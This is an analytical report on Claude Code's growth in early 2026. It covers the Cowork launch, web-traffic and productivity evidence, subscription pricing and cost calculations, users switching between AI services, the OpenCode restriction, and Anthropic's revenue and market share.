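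A Cowork user chooses a folder and describes a task, such as making a spreadsheet of expenses from 60 screenshots of receipts. Claude makes a plan, reads the images, creates the spreadsheet and reports its progress. The user can add tasks while it works. Claude can read and edit files only in folders the user has opened to it, and it asks before taking significant actions.

Cherny said that the team built Cowork in about ten days and that Claude Code wrote "pretty much" all of the code. This became a popular anecdote about the tool's power, but the ten days, like Dogan's hour, came after a good deal of preparation. The product manager Felix Rieseberg said that the team had already explored ideas and made prototypes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code*. Cowork also reused much of Claude Code itself, and Anthropic released it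 as a "research preview" with some rough edges.

At first Cowork was available only on Macs and only to Max subscribers, who paid $100 or $200 a month, so most of its intended users could not easily try it. Anthropic extended it to $20 Pro subscribers on 16 January, to Team and Enterprise customers on 23 January and to Windows on 10 February.

Cowork was friendlier to use than Claude Code, but letting an agent change files was still risky. Lee argued that Claude Code differed from an ordinary chatbot mainly in how much risk and responsibility the user took on. Anthropic warned at launch that Cowork could delete files if told to, and might misunderstand instructions. In February gu-log (2026) retold a story from The Atlantic about a venture capitalist who asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and found that it had deleted files. Someone tidying a family computer may not keep backups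 or know how to restore them, as a programmer probably would.

### Measuring the attention

By late January, the financial press was covering Claude Code. The description of Bloomberg's podcast episode *Why the Tech World Is Going Crazy for Claude Code* (2026) called it the new hot thing that everyone was talking about, as Gemini had been in late 2025. Two measurements in Olson's article give some idea of how far the interest had spread.

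Claude's total web audience in December was more than double that of a year earlier, according to Similarweb, which estimates website traffic. Sensor Tower, another market-intelligence firm, found that Claude had 12% more daily desktop visitors in the first weeks of January than in December. Nolan wrote in Fortune only that daily visitors were up 12% "year-to-date", without mentioning the comparison with December, so a reader could easily mistake the figure for a full year's growth.

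The doubling mostly reflects growth from before the holidays, because it compares December 2025 with December 2024, and only the last week of the month belongs to the viral period. Gemini's visits also grew, by 564% over the same twelve months, according to Similarweb data that Aigazine reported. An AI directory's page on *Claude* shows visits to Claude falling by 4% from November to December. The page gives no source for its data, so that figure deserves little weight by itself, but Similarweb also found that visits to AI sites as a whole declined over the winter break.

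The 12% rise is closer to the right dates, though some of it may come from people returning to work. Similarweb's figures for the whole of January show visits to Claude's website rising by 17.5% from December, compared with 19.2% for Gemini, 15.8% for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and 3.7% for ChatGPT, Aigazine reported. Gemini grew slightly faster than Claude even in the month when much of the technology industry seemed to be talking about Claude. Claude's larger jump came in February, when its visits rose by 43% and ChatGPT's fell by 6.5%.

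Claude was also starting from a small base. On 16 January ChatGPT had 64.6% of worldwide traffic to AI websites and Gemini had 22%, according to Similarweb data in PPC Land. Grok and DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, together had 6.8%, which left less than 7% for Claude and every other service in the ranking. Gemini passed 2 billion visits that month, according to preliminary data reported by Fortune (2026).

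Web traffic is a poor measure of Claude Code in particular. A programmer who works in the terminal all day may never open Claude's website, and a company that uses Claude through the API doesn't need to. The OECD, which used Similarweb's data to study chatbots, noted that the figures leave out use through APIs and inside other products, and that they are estimates from a panel with its own biases. The traffic figures could miss a large increase in coding with Claude, which would show up more clearly in sales.

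### Testing the productivity claims

Ubl told Olson that he had finished in a week a complex project that would have taken about a year without AI. Andrew Duca, chief executive of the cryptocurrency tax service Awaken Tax, believed that Claude Code made him five times more productive, and had dropped a plan to hire engineers.

Even allowing for Ubl's long days, his estimate implies that he worked about 27 times as fast as usual, since seven ten-hour days come to 70 hours and a normal working year is about 1,900. Nobody can check this, because he did not also do the project without AI. Vercel also benefits when more people build apps with Claude Code, because it hosts such apps.

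Programmers can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, the research organisation METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 real tasks, some with AI tools and some without. Dubach recounts that they took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools were much weaker than Opus 4.5, so the slowdown is out of date, but the mistaken estimates are still a reason to look for evidence beyond Duca's and Ubl's own impressions.

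*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence from 802 developers at a software company and 196,212 pull requests made between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and Claude Code soon became the main one.

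The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not have caused all of that increase, so He and colleagues compared each developer's change after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose use of AI had stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while comparable coworkers go from 20 to 22, the developer would probably have reached 22 without AI. The estimated gain from AI is therefore the increase from 22 to 30, or about 36%, rather than the full 50%.

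By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and continued to rise with use. The main estimate is that developers were producing 1.46 times as many pull requests by April 2026. That is a large gain for a whole company, though far smaller than Duca's fivefold gain. Its exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Some alternative calculations gave a much smaller effect.

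The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company turned to automated reviewers, and the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which suggests that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but the researchers could not rule out slower damage.

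He and colleagues could not tell whether the improvement came from better models or heavier use, because developers were using AI more every month. The share of pull requests labelled as AI-written climbed most steeply after the release of Opus 4.5. To test whether new models caused the improvement, they looked for the effect of an imaginary release in August 2025, when no new model had come out. It appeared to help as much as the real releases.

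A pull request is only one step towards software that someone can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the whole process for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer (such as Claude Code), and agents that work alone in the cloud.

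| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

The 2.8 for commits is the 180% increase in coding activity that press accounts often quote, and the 1.3 for releases is a 30% increase. With agents like Claude Code alone, developers wrote 741% more lines of code but released 20% more software, an even sharper contrast. Autocomplete accounted for roughly the other 10 percentage points of the increase in releases. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents because those agents cannot release software directly.

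Demirer and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the work that people still do. Suppose a release takes ten days, four for writing code and six for deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If an agent makes the writing ten times faster, the four days shrink to 0.4, but the release still takes 6.4 days. The developer can then make only about 56% more releases. Most of Dogan's year at Google likewise went into choosing a design.

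The researchers also looked for new software in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total usage had not. Many of the new apps had few or no users, either because they weren't very good or because people had not found them yet.

Ubl and Duca may still have been right despite these averages. Ubl was building something new, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer code collections. In older ones, the increase was only about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. Someone working alone on a new project can also skip the meetings and reviews that slow down a large team. But a manager who expected a whole department to become five times as productive would have been disappointed, even at a company with an unlimited AI budget.

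The studies are less useful for judging what Claude Code did for people who don't program. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out software made for internal use, and an app store would not count a tool someone makes for a single household. Lewis's fridge scanner, for example, could save her several trips to the shops without adding to the number of releases or downloads.

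## Why some subscribers moved from ChatGPT and Gemini to Claude

Anthropic doubled Claude's usage limits over the holidays. When the higher limits ended on 31 December, people who had grown used to them had to decide how much to pay for Claude. Over the next few weeks, some cancelled ChatGPT or Gemini and published their reasons. Others added Claude to the services they already had, and some left Claude because they kept hitting its limits.

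### Plans and prices in January 2026

All three companies charged about $20 a month for their standard plan, but their cheaper and more expensive plans differed. The table lists US prices.

| Monthly price | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | No plan | Go: more messages with GPT-5.2 Instant, with ads to come | AI Plus: 30 prompts a day with Gemini 3 Pro |
| $20 | Pro: includes Claude Code | Plus: GPT-5.2 Thinking and Codex | AI Pro: 100 prompts a day with Gemini 3 Pro |
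| $100 | Max 5x: five times Pro's usage per session | No plan | No plan |
| $200 | Max 20x: twenty times Pro's usage per session | Pro: GPT-5.2 Pro and early access to new features | No plan |
| $250 | No plan | No plan | AI Ultra: 500 prompts a day with Gemini 3 Pro |

Anthropic's *Pricing* also listed Claude Pro at $200 a year, or about $17 a month. A Team seat with Claude Code cost $150 a month, with a minimum of five people. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) announced the $8 plan's US launch on 16 January. Google's equivalent arrived on 27 January, according to Android Authority's *Google's best AI plan comes to the US for just $8* (2026), and Google let subscribers share it with five family members.

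Claude was the cheapest next step for a programmer who had outgrown a $20 plan. Only Anthropic had a plan at $100. ChatGPT Plus subscribers had to move up to Pro at $200, and Google AI Pro subscribers had to move up to a $250 plan.

The limits are hard to compare because the companies counted use differently. Google counted prompts per day. In mid-January it began counting Thinking and Pro prompts separately, so an AI Pro subscriber who had used up 100 Pro prompts still had 300 Thinking prompts, Li reported in *Google separates, raises Gemini 3 ‘Thinking’ and ‘Pro’ usage limits*. The $8 AI Plus plan allowed 90 Thinking prompts, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini details AI Plus limits, rolls out NotebookLM integration on iOS*.

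Anthropic gave subscribers a usage allowance that reset every five hours. Anthropic's *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* estimated that the allowance would cover at least 225 messages on the $100 plan and 900 on the $200 plan, if conversations were fairly short and used a less demanding model. Claude Code and chat drew on the same allowance, so a morning of coding could leave a subscriber unable to chat until the next reset.

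Anthropic had also added weekly limits in August 2025 and expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. In the announcement, which Willison (2025) quoted, the company said that some people ran Claude Code around the clock and that one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan".

### What a heavy user would pay

Suppose a programmer uses Claude Code with Opus 4.5 on 20 days a month and gives it five tasks a day. Each task takes 40 steps, over which the conversation grows steadily to the model's limit of 200,000 tokens. The model therefore reads an average of 100,000 tokens and writes 500 at each step, or 4 million read and 20,000 written per task. Over a day, it reads 20 million tokens and writes 100,000.

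At $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, that would cost $102.50 a day, or $2,050 a month. But only 5% of the tokens read in each task (200,000 of 4 million) are new. Anthropic charged $6.25 per million tokens to store new text and a discounted price for the other 95%, which was already stored.

| One working day | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, read and stored | 1 million | $6.25 | $6.25 |
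| Stored input, read again | 19 million | $0.50 | $9.50 |
| Output | 0.1 million | $25.00 | $2.50 |
| Total | 20.1 million | | $18.25 |

The monthly bill is then $365. If the work fits within the plans' limits, the $200 plan would save the programmer $165 and the $100 plan $265. The $100 plan pays for itself on the sixth working day and the $200 plan on the eleventh. A programmer with one such task a day would pay $73 a month by the token, so the $100 plan would waste money, but the $20 plan might be enough.

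The estimate depends heavily on stored input. The 95% share is realistic, since the user aray07 found the same proportion after logging 11 five-hour sessions in March 2026. But standard storage lasts only five minutes, so if the programmer returns from lunch to a 200,000-token conversation, the next step costs $1.25 to read and store it all again, instead of 10 cents.

The example describes an unusually heavy user. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* put the average cost of Claude Code at $6 per developer per day, and below $12 for 90% of users. Those figures were for Sonnet 4. Opus 4.5's prices were two thirds higher, so the same use would cost $10 on average and less than $20 for 90% of users. A developer who spends $18.25 a day is therefore close to the top tenth.

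Some people used far more. In May 2026, Willison calculated that his last 30 days of Claude Code, for which he paid $100, would have cost $1,199.79 at API prices. In *ccusage*, the blogger jmduke reported getting $2,422.13 of use from a $200 plan. Outsiders can't work out Anthropic's losses from these savings because they don't know how much it costs to run the models. Cursor, which makes a competing AI code editor, estimated that a $200 plan could use up to $2,000 of computing in 2025. A person who had seen other analyses put the figure at about $5,000 in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*.

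A $100 plan could also replace several smaller bills. In *Dumping ChatGPT for Claude*, the blogger joshtronic describes paying more than $50 a month in December 2025 for Cursor and metered use of Claude Code, plus a ChatGPT subscription. If the subscription was the $20 plan, the total was over $70. Within a week of deciding to concentrate on Claude, joshtronic moved from the free version to Pro and then to the $100 plan, because of repeatedly reaching the limits with Opus. For perhaps $30 more a month, the blogger could stop monitoring usage charges and felt "pretty limitless".

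At $200, few people will pay for two services. Willison (2025) predicted in July 2025 that most professional engineers could justify one such subscription but not two, and that those who chose one would be less likely to try the alternatives. A company that wins a heavy user therefore has a good chance of getting that person's whole budget for these services.

### Coding, advertising and quotas

The blogger joshtronic switched to Claude mainly because of coding. Claude Code had repeatedly fixed problems that Cursor's agent had caused, while Codex, joshtronic wrote, "didn't impress me at all". Joshtronic also disliked OpenAI's ties to Microsoft and wanted an assistant that disagreed more often. When the post appeared, though, joshtronic had cancelled only Cursor and was still paying for ChatGPT.

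Heather Meeker, a technology licensing lawyer, also praised Claude's coding, saying it "writes code like a superhero". But in *The Great Subscription Pivot of January 2026*, Meeker (2026) described cancelling other software, not ChatGPT or Gemini. She cancelled a $6-a-month receipt tracker because Claude could put her receipts into a spreadsheet, Adobe because Gemini made better images, and Microsoft 365 because Google's free tools were good enough. She saved at most $50 a month, more than half of it from Adobe. Claude was her main paid AI service, though she had reached its limit while processing the receipts and expected to pay for Google's AI later in the year. Her review is better evidence that general assistants were replacing specialised software than that Claude was replacing its rivals.

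Advertising gave people another reason to leave ChatGPT. On 16 January, OpenAI announced a test in which ads would appear below an answer when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation. It promised to label the ads, to keep them from influencing answers, and not to show conversations or sell users' data to advertisers. It would not show ads to users under 18 or near subjects such as health and politics.

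Alberto Romero, who writes The Algorithmic Bridge, called the announcement a "deal breaker". He objected that people would now have to pay for an assistant that put their interests first, and that nobody could check whether OpenAI kept its promises. In his example, a free user who asks about a new car gets several suggestions from Volkswagen and cannot know what the answer would have been without a sponsor. He deleted ChatGPT for the first time since November 2022.

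Romero called the ads a symptom of a bigger problem. He distrusted Altman, who in 2024 had described advertising as a last resort, and thought OpenAI was exploiting ChatGPT's popularity instead of keeping its technical lead. He considered both Claude and Gemini better than ChatGPT, but didn't say he had subscribed to either. He expected most users to complain about the ads and then forget about them.

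Advertising was a weak reason for subscribers on the $20 plan to leave, because under OpenAI's rules their plan would stay ad-free. It could still matter to people who saw it as a sign of where the company was heading. One of Romero's readers predicted that ads would reach the paid plans too.

Google lost some customers over quotas. In *Just cancelled my AI ultra subscription*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complained that the company had cut quotas "with zero communication". The user sarcastically thanked the team behind Antigravity, Google's coding tool, for prompting a switch to Claude Max 20x. 9to5Google reported that Google cut the price of Ultra to $200 in May; before then, the switch would have saved $50 a month. The post probably dates from the spring, so it is poor evidence about January.

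Another discussion on the forum, *Looking to move away. Are You Staying?*, also dates from after January, since its participants compare Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The person who started it found Opus far better than Gemini, which kept changing code unrelated to the request, and wondered whether to spend $100 on Claude Code. But a user who replied had already left Google for OpenAI's $200 plan and thought GPT-5.4 beat Claude at everything except interface design.

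### People who left Claude or paid for several services

Claude's limits drove some customers away. In January, a programmer called fgonzag described on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, how he had cut his AI spending from nearly $500 a month. He had moved from Anthropic's and OpenAI's top plans to their $20 plans, then cancelled both. He kept Google's $20 plan, which he called "super cheap", for planning, and did most of his coding with free models on his own computer. He said these were not as good as Opus 4.5 but were consistent. Another user, oblio, objected that this had probably taken weeks of research and a few thousand dollars of hardware. Few subscribers would follow fgonzag's example, but his complaint that commercial services were inconsistent applied to Claude as well as ChatGPT.

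A user in *Extremely Frustrated with Claude Usage Limit Reset*, another thread on Google's forum, had downgraded from Claude's $200 plan to the $20 one and intended to try ChatGPT. They warned that a $20 plan would support only a day or two of work a week with Anthropic's agents. Someone who came to Claude for coding might therefore get much less of it for $20 than they expected.

At least one person who paid for $20 plans from both OpenAI and Anthropic got more use out of OpenAI's. Anand published a monthly record of what his use would have cost at API prices. In January 2026, when Claude Code was getting wide attention in the industry, he used $100.89 of Codex and $20.28 of Claude, barely more than his Claude subscription cost. These are the amounts he used, not the most he could have used, but he wrote that he chose Codex more often mainly because it was "a lot cheaper". He also found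 it a bit more diligent.

Subscribing to Claude did not necessarily mean cancelling ChatGPT. Willison also kept both services, and in May he was paying Anthropic and OpenAI $100 a month each. OpenAI by then had a plan at that price too, and he had used $980.37 worth of Codex in the previous 30 days.

### The OpenCode restriction

Anthropic annoyed some of its most enthusiastic customers in the second week of January by blocking a popular way to use their subscriptions. OpenCode, a free coding agent that can run on models from several companies, had let users log in with a Claude subscription and then identified itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. This gave users Opus 4.5 for a flat fee instead of paying by the token.

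On 9 January Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, confirmed that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards against this, VentureBeat reported. The new checks also banned some accounts by mistake, and Anthropic reversed those bans. Subscribers could still use Claude Code, and OpenCode users could still reach Claude through the API at the normal price.

Shihipar gave technical reasons. Outside tools produced unusual traffic without the diagnostic data that Claude Code sends, so Anthropic had trouble investigating faults. Users also blamed Claude when another company's software failed. Users on Hacker News thought the real reason was money, and compared the subscriptions to an all-you-can-eat buffet, since an agent can work all night for the same fee. One popular technique, named after Ralph Wiggum of *The Simpsons*, fed Claude's errors back to it until the code passed its tests.

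The two explanations are compatible, and the sums above make the financial one easy to believe. One commenter said a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 of tokens at API prices. Anthropic could control the pace of subscribers' usage only in its own harness.

David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web-development framework Ruby on Rails, called the decision "very customer hostile". A developer known as banteg thought Anthropic had been gentle, since it could have closed the accounts or charged their owners API prices retroactively. Some developers cancelled their subscriptions, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), and OpenCode quickly released a version that worked with ChatGPT Plus and Pro. OpenAI cooperated, so those developers had an alternative. No one published a count of the cancellations.

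In mid-February, Google similarly restricted subscribers who had connected their accounts to OpenClaw, another independent agent, according to Falcao's *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. A few days later, Anthropic wrote its own rule explicitly into its consumer terms. In April it extended the block to OpenClaw and similar tools, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that in May Anthropic let subscribers use outside tools again, but only with a separate monthly credit, while OpenAI courted dissatisfied subscribers.

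### QuitGPT and the Pentagon dispute

Politics became a prominent reason for switching in February. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT spread on Reddit and Instagram early that month, after filings showed that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to a group supporting Donald Trump. Anger grew when news reports revealed that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, was using a tool based on GPT-4 in its hiring. Others joined because they found GPT-5.2 long-winded and preachy. The organisers recommended Claude, Gemini and the search assistant Perplexity, according to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*.

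The number in that headline is the organisers' own unverified count of people who had pledged to cancel. Even if all of them had been paying subscribers and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost 1.4% of its 50 million subscribers and about $14 million a month.

A larger wave followed at the end of February. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without safeguards against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI made a deal with it. Within days, Socrates (2026), a blogger who had interviewed AI researchers for 17 years, cancelled ChatGPT and moved to Claude. In *Why I Cancelled ChatGPT and Switched to Claude*, he wrote that he switched "not because of the technology" but because of the companies' values. By then the campaign claimed that 1.5 million people had cancelled or stopped using ChatGPT, another figure without independent support.

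The app-research firm Sensor Tower measured a spike in ChatGPT uninstalls after the Pentagon deal, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI's free-for-all era may be coming to an end*. Many of these people may never have opened Claude Code. Their decisions show that Anthropic's reputation could win customers, but they are little evidence of whether its coding agent had done so in January.

### Evidence from card payments and market shares

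The best independent evidence about paying customers comes from Indagari, which analysed card payments by about 28 million US consumers for the news site TechCrunch. New subscriptions to Claude rose most steeply from late January through February, according to EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*. Most new customers chose the $20 plan, so savings for heavy users on the $100 and $200 plans can explain only a minority of purchases. Former subscribers also returned in record numbers in February.

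Card records show when people paid and how much, but not why, and the timing fits several explanations. Late January came just after Claude Code's viral weeks and the launch of Cowork. The period also included the row over ChatGPT's ads, Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials mocking them, the QuitGPT campaign, and early coverage of the Pentagon dispute.

Press accounts also disagree about how much Claude grew. EMARKETER attributes to Indagari the figure that paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, while PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* attributes it to Anthropic. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports a later Indagari analysis, which ran to mid-May and found that paying consumers had increased by about 75% since January. If the doubling was Anthropic's own worldwide figure, it could be consistent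 with slower growth in an American sample. Both figures indicate rapid growth, and The Next Web reports that it continued after a spike in sign-ups in March.

None of these accounts includes a separate figure for January or the number of new Claude customers who cancelled ChatGPT or Gemini. The evidence that subscribers switched that month is therefore anecdotal, and comes mostly from programmers and people who write about technology. OpenAI gained roughly 15 million paying subscribers between July 2025 and February 2026, so fewer subscribers left than joined.

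By the end of May, ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market had fallen to 46.4%, Nolan reports from Sensor Tower's data. Gemini had 27.7% and Claude about 10.3%. ChatGPT's share had fallen below half for the first time in March, according to The Next Web, but it was still growing and passed 1 billion monthly users in May. These shares can't be compared directly with Similarweb's January figures, which measured website visits.

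Claude had the highest proportion of paying users, at 13%, more than twice ChatGPT's in February by OpenAI's own figures. This fits the idea that Claude attracted people willing to pay for help with their work, but the percentage doesn't show how many subscribers Claude had. PYMNTS cites March estimates of 18 million to 30 million consumer users, which would mean about 2 million to 4 million paying customers. If Sensor Tower's shares count monthly users, however, ChatGPT's 1 billion would imply more than 220 million for Claude, nearly 29 million of them paying. Anthropic had not published a number that would settle this. Sensor Tower also found that ChatGPT was better at keeping new users, although Claude was catching up.

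## Claude Code's revenue and Anthropic's business customers

Most of Anthropic's sales are to companies, which buy Claude mainly through the API and workplace plans, so website visits and consumers' card payments don't reflect them. Anthropic's revenue changed much more than either of those measures during Claude Code's viral weeks.

### From $1 billion to $2.5 billion

When Anthropic announced its funding round on 12 February 2026, it said Claude Code's run-rate revenue was more than $2.5 billion, more than double the level at the start of the year. When it bought Bun, Anthropic had put the run rate for November at $1 billion, which some press accounts reported as revenue rather than run-rate revenue. These run rates are equivalent to monthly revenue of about $83 million in November and about $208 million in February.

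Most of the growth came after New Year. If Claude Code's run-rate revenue more than doubled to reach about $2.5 billion, it can't have been much above $1.25 billion on 1 January. It had therefore grown by about a quarter at most since November, then more than doubled in six weeks. This fits Toner's view that the models improved first and that people needed the holidays to try them.

Measuring from New Year makes the growth look faster, though. Anthropic later explained that it calculates run-rate revenue from the last 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If it used the same method in January, the starting figure included the Christmas break, when many offices were closed. Measured from November to February instead, revenue rose two and a half times.

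Weekly users also doubled between New Year and mid-February, so the average user was paying about as much as before. Business subscriptions quadrupled, and companies came to provide more than half of Claude Code's revenue.

Anthropic's total run-rate revenue rose from about $9 billion to $14 billion in the same six weeks. Claude Code's share rose from 14% or less at New Year to about 18% in February ($2.5 billion of $14 billion). It accounted for at least $1.25 billion, or a quarter, of the $5 billion increase. The Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, which cites CNBC, credits the company's growth in 2026 largely to Claude Code. That claim is too strong if it refers only to what customers paid for Claude Code itself.

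The claim is easier to defend if it refers to coding in general. Cursor, GitHub Copilot and the coding company Cognition all buy Claude through the API and build it into their own products. A programmer who uses Claude inside Cursor adds to Anthropic's revenue but not to Claude Code's.

### How one customer's bill grows

An agent resends its earlier work at every step, so one task can bring in far more revenue than a chatbot's answer. At Opus 4.5's prices, a 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer costs 1.75 cents. One 40-step task for the heavy user described earlier costs about $3.65, as much as about 200 such questions, even with the discount for stored text.

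Sales can then grow a lot without any new customers. Suppose a company lets 20 of its 500 programmers try Claude Code, and each uses $10 worth a day, roughly the average for Opus 4.5. Over 20 working days the bill is $4,000, or $48,000 a year. If the company gives the tool to all 500, it pays $100,000 a month and becomes a customer worth $1.2 million a year. If the programmers start leaving agents to work alone for longer, the bill rises again.

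Weave, which tracked more than 200 companies, found that their number of active Claude Code users tripled in the first half of 2026 and the cost per user more than doubled, so spending rose more than sixfold. Many engineers still didn't want to switch to another tool. The Information published the figures in July, and Huxiu's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* ("Has Codex begun to strike back at Claude Code?", 2026) repeats them.

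Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts Anthropic's revenue retention at about 900%. By the usual definition, this means that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900, even after accounting for those who left. Software companies usually consider 120% a good rate.

Office workers who don't write code each bring in much less revenue for Anthropic than programmers do. They use less than $75 a month each, on average, on its Enterprise plan, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the company's share prospectus. The programmers in the example use $200. Anthropic can make up part of the difference because most companies employ far more office workers than programmers. According to the prospectus, Cowork gained users faster than Claude Code did at the same age, though Claude Code started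 as an experimental tool for people comfortable with a terminal.

### The customers

In February 2026, more than 500 customers were each spending at a rate of over $1 million a year, up from a dozen two years earlier. Less than two months later there were more than 1,000, according to The Next Web. By the end of September there were more than 1,900, including about 250 that had spent at least $10 million, according to the prospectus.

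Anthropic defined large customers more strictly in September than in February. The February count used run-rate revenue, so a company that had just started spending $100,000 a month would qualify as a $1.2 million customer. The September count used revenue from the previous 12 months, so the same company would have needed ten months to qualify. The number of large customers therefore grew by more than the two figures suggest.

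Anthropic still depended heavily on a few customers. Sacra reports that the five largest supplied about a quarter of its revenue and that customers spending more than $100,000 supplied 74%. The Next Web attributes 80% of revenue to customers spending more than $1 million, which is hard to reconcile with Sacra's lower figure for a much larger group. The 80% probably refers to business customers of all sizes, since MediaPost gave a similar share for them.

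DQIndia's *Anthropic buys Bun as Claude Code hits USD 1B run rate* reports that Netflix, Spotify, KPMG, L'Oréal and Salesforce had adopted Claude Code by December 2025. NASA engineers used it to plan a drive by the Perseverance rover on Mars. Anthropic also counted eight of the ten largest American companies as Claude customers, but a company could qualify with a single small team. Accenture's agreement to train 30,000 of its staff on Claude is a better sign of scale. If all of them used it regularly, they would bring in $72 million a year at $200 a month each, or $27 million at $75.

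Microsoft was the most surprising user, because it sells a competitor, GitHub Copilot. In January The Verge reported that Microsoft had asked thousands of employees to install Claude Code, including some who didn't program, and expected its engineers to compare it with Copilot. Microsoft had also agreed to invest in Anthropic, so it stood to gain from the tool's success. But its engineers could have used Copilot without paying an outside supplier, which makes their interest in Claude Code more persuasive than a customer's quote in a press release.

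### Estimates of market share

Anthropic led OpenAI among businesses before Claude Code went viral, according to two sets of figures. In the summer of 2025, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed about 150 technical decision-makers at companies and estimated that Anthropic had 32% of companies' use of language models, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. According to Fortune's December 2025 cover story, OpenAI disputed the result because Menlo had invested in Anthropic and the sample was small.

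The small sample is a serious problem. If each of the 150 people had named one main supplier, 48 would have chosen Anthropic and about 38 OpenAI. Anthropic's lead would have vanished if five people had switched from Anthropic to OpenAI, so a different group of 150 could easily have put OpenAI first.

HSBC, a bank, estimated shares of spending rather than use, and gave Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 29% and Google 22%. Spending and use can produce different rankings, because a company that splits its requests evenly between two suppliers spends more with the one that charges more. Here both estimates gave the same order, but HSBC found a wider gap. OpenAI's count of 1 million business customers to Anthropic's 330,000 is compatible with both estimates, since OpenAI could have many small customers while Anthropic had more of the large ones.

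The two estimates suggest that Anthropic was already strong with businesses when programmers began recommending Claude Code to their employers, but they can't show what effect the holidays had.

### The 4% of GitHub commits

The most quoted measure of Claude Code's reach came from the research firm SemiAnalysis. On 5 February, *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) estimated that Claude Code was writing 4% of public commits on GitHub. Anthropic repeated the estimate a week later and added that the share had doubled in a month.

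By default, Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as a co-author to each commit, so outsiders can search for its work. A count based on this line would miss commits where the user had removed it, as well as code that Claude wrote inside another company's product. It would also give a corrected spelling mistake the same weight as 5,000 new lines of code, and would count a commit in full even if the programmer had written half of it.

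Public commits also exclude private projects, where companies keep most of their code. More than half of Claude Code's revenue came from companies, so Claude Code's share of their work could have been quite different. A 4% share of public commits doesn't support the claim by O'Laughlin and colleagues that AI had "consumed all of software development".

They forecast that Claude Code would account for more than 20% of "all daily commits" by the end of 2026, this time omitting the word "public". That required the share to grow fivefold in about eleven months, or 16% a month. This was much slower than the previous month's doubling, which could not have continued for long because five more doublings would have taken the share past 100%.

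Later revenue estimates are a poor test of the forecast. One data firm estimated that Claude Code's revenue grew sixfold between February and August. If its commits had grown as fast, its share of all commits would have risen from 4% to 24%. But spending per user had also risen considerably, so revenue grew faster than the number of users. Rival agents were also producing more commits, which raised the total SemiAnalysis used to calculate that share.

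### Passing OpenAI

O'Laughlin and colleagues also wrote that Anthropic was already adding more revenue each month than OpenAI. Other figures support this claim. Anthropic added $5 billion in run-rate revenue between New Year and 12 February. OpenAI added about $3.6 billion by the end of February, according to Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026).

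| 2025–26 | Anthropic's run-rate revenue | OpenAI's run-rate revenue |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | $21.4 billion |
| February | $14 billion | more than $25 billion |
| April | more than $30 billion | about $25 billion |
| End of July | more than $65 billion | more than $40 billion |
| Autumn | about $81 billion (31 October) | about $50 billion (end of November) |

Willison (2026) collected Anthropic's announcements from the first half of the year, which also include a figure of $47 billion in May. OpenAI's last figure comes from The Wall Street Journal. According to The Next Web, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April, four months after Amodei had said this was likely to happen within a year.

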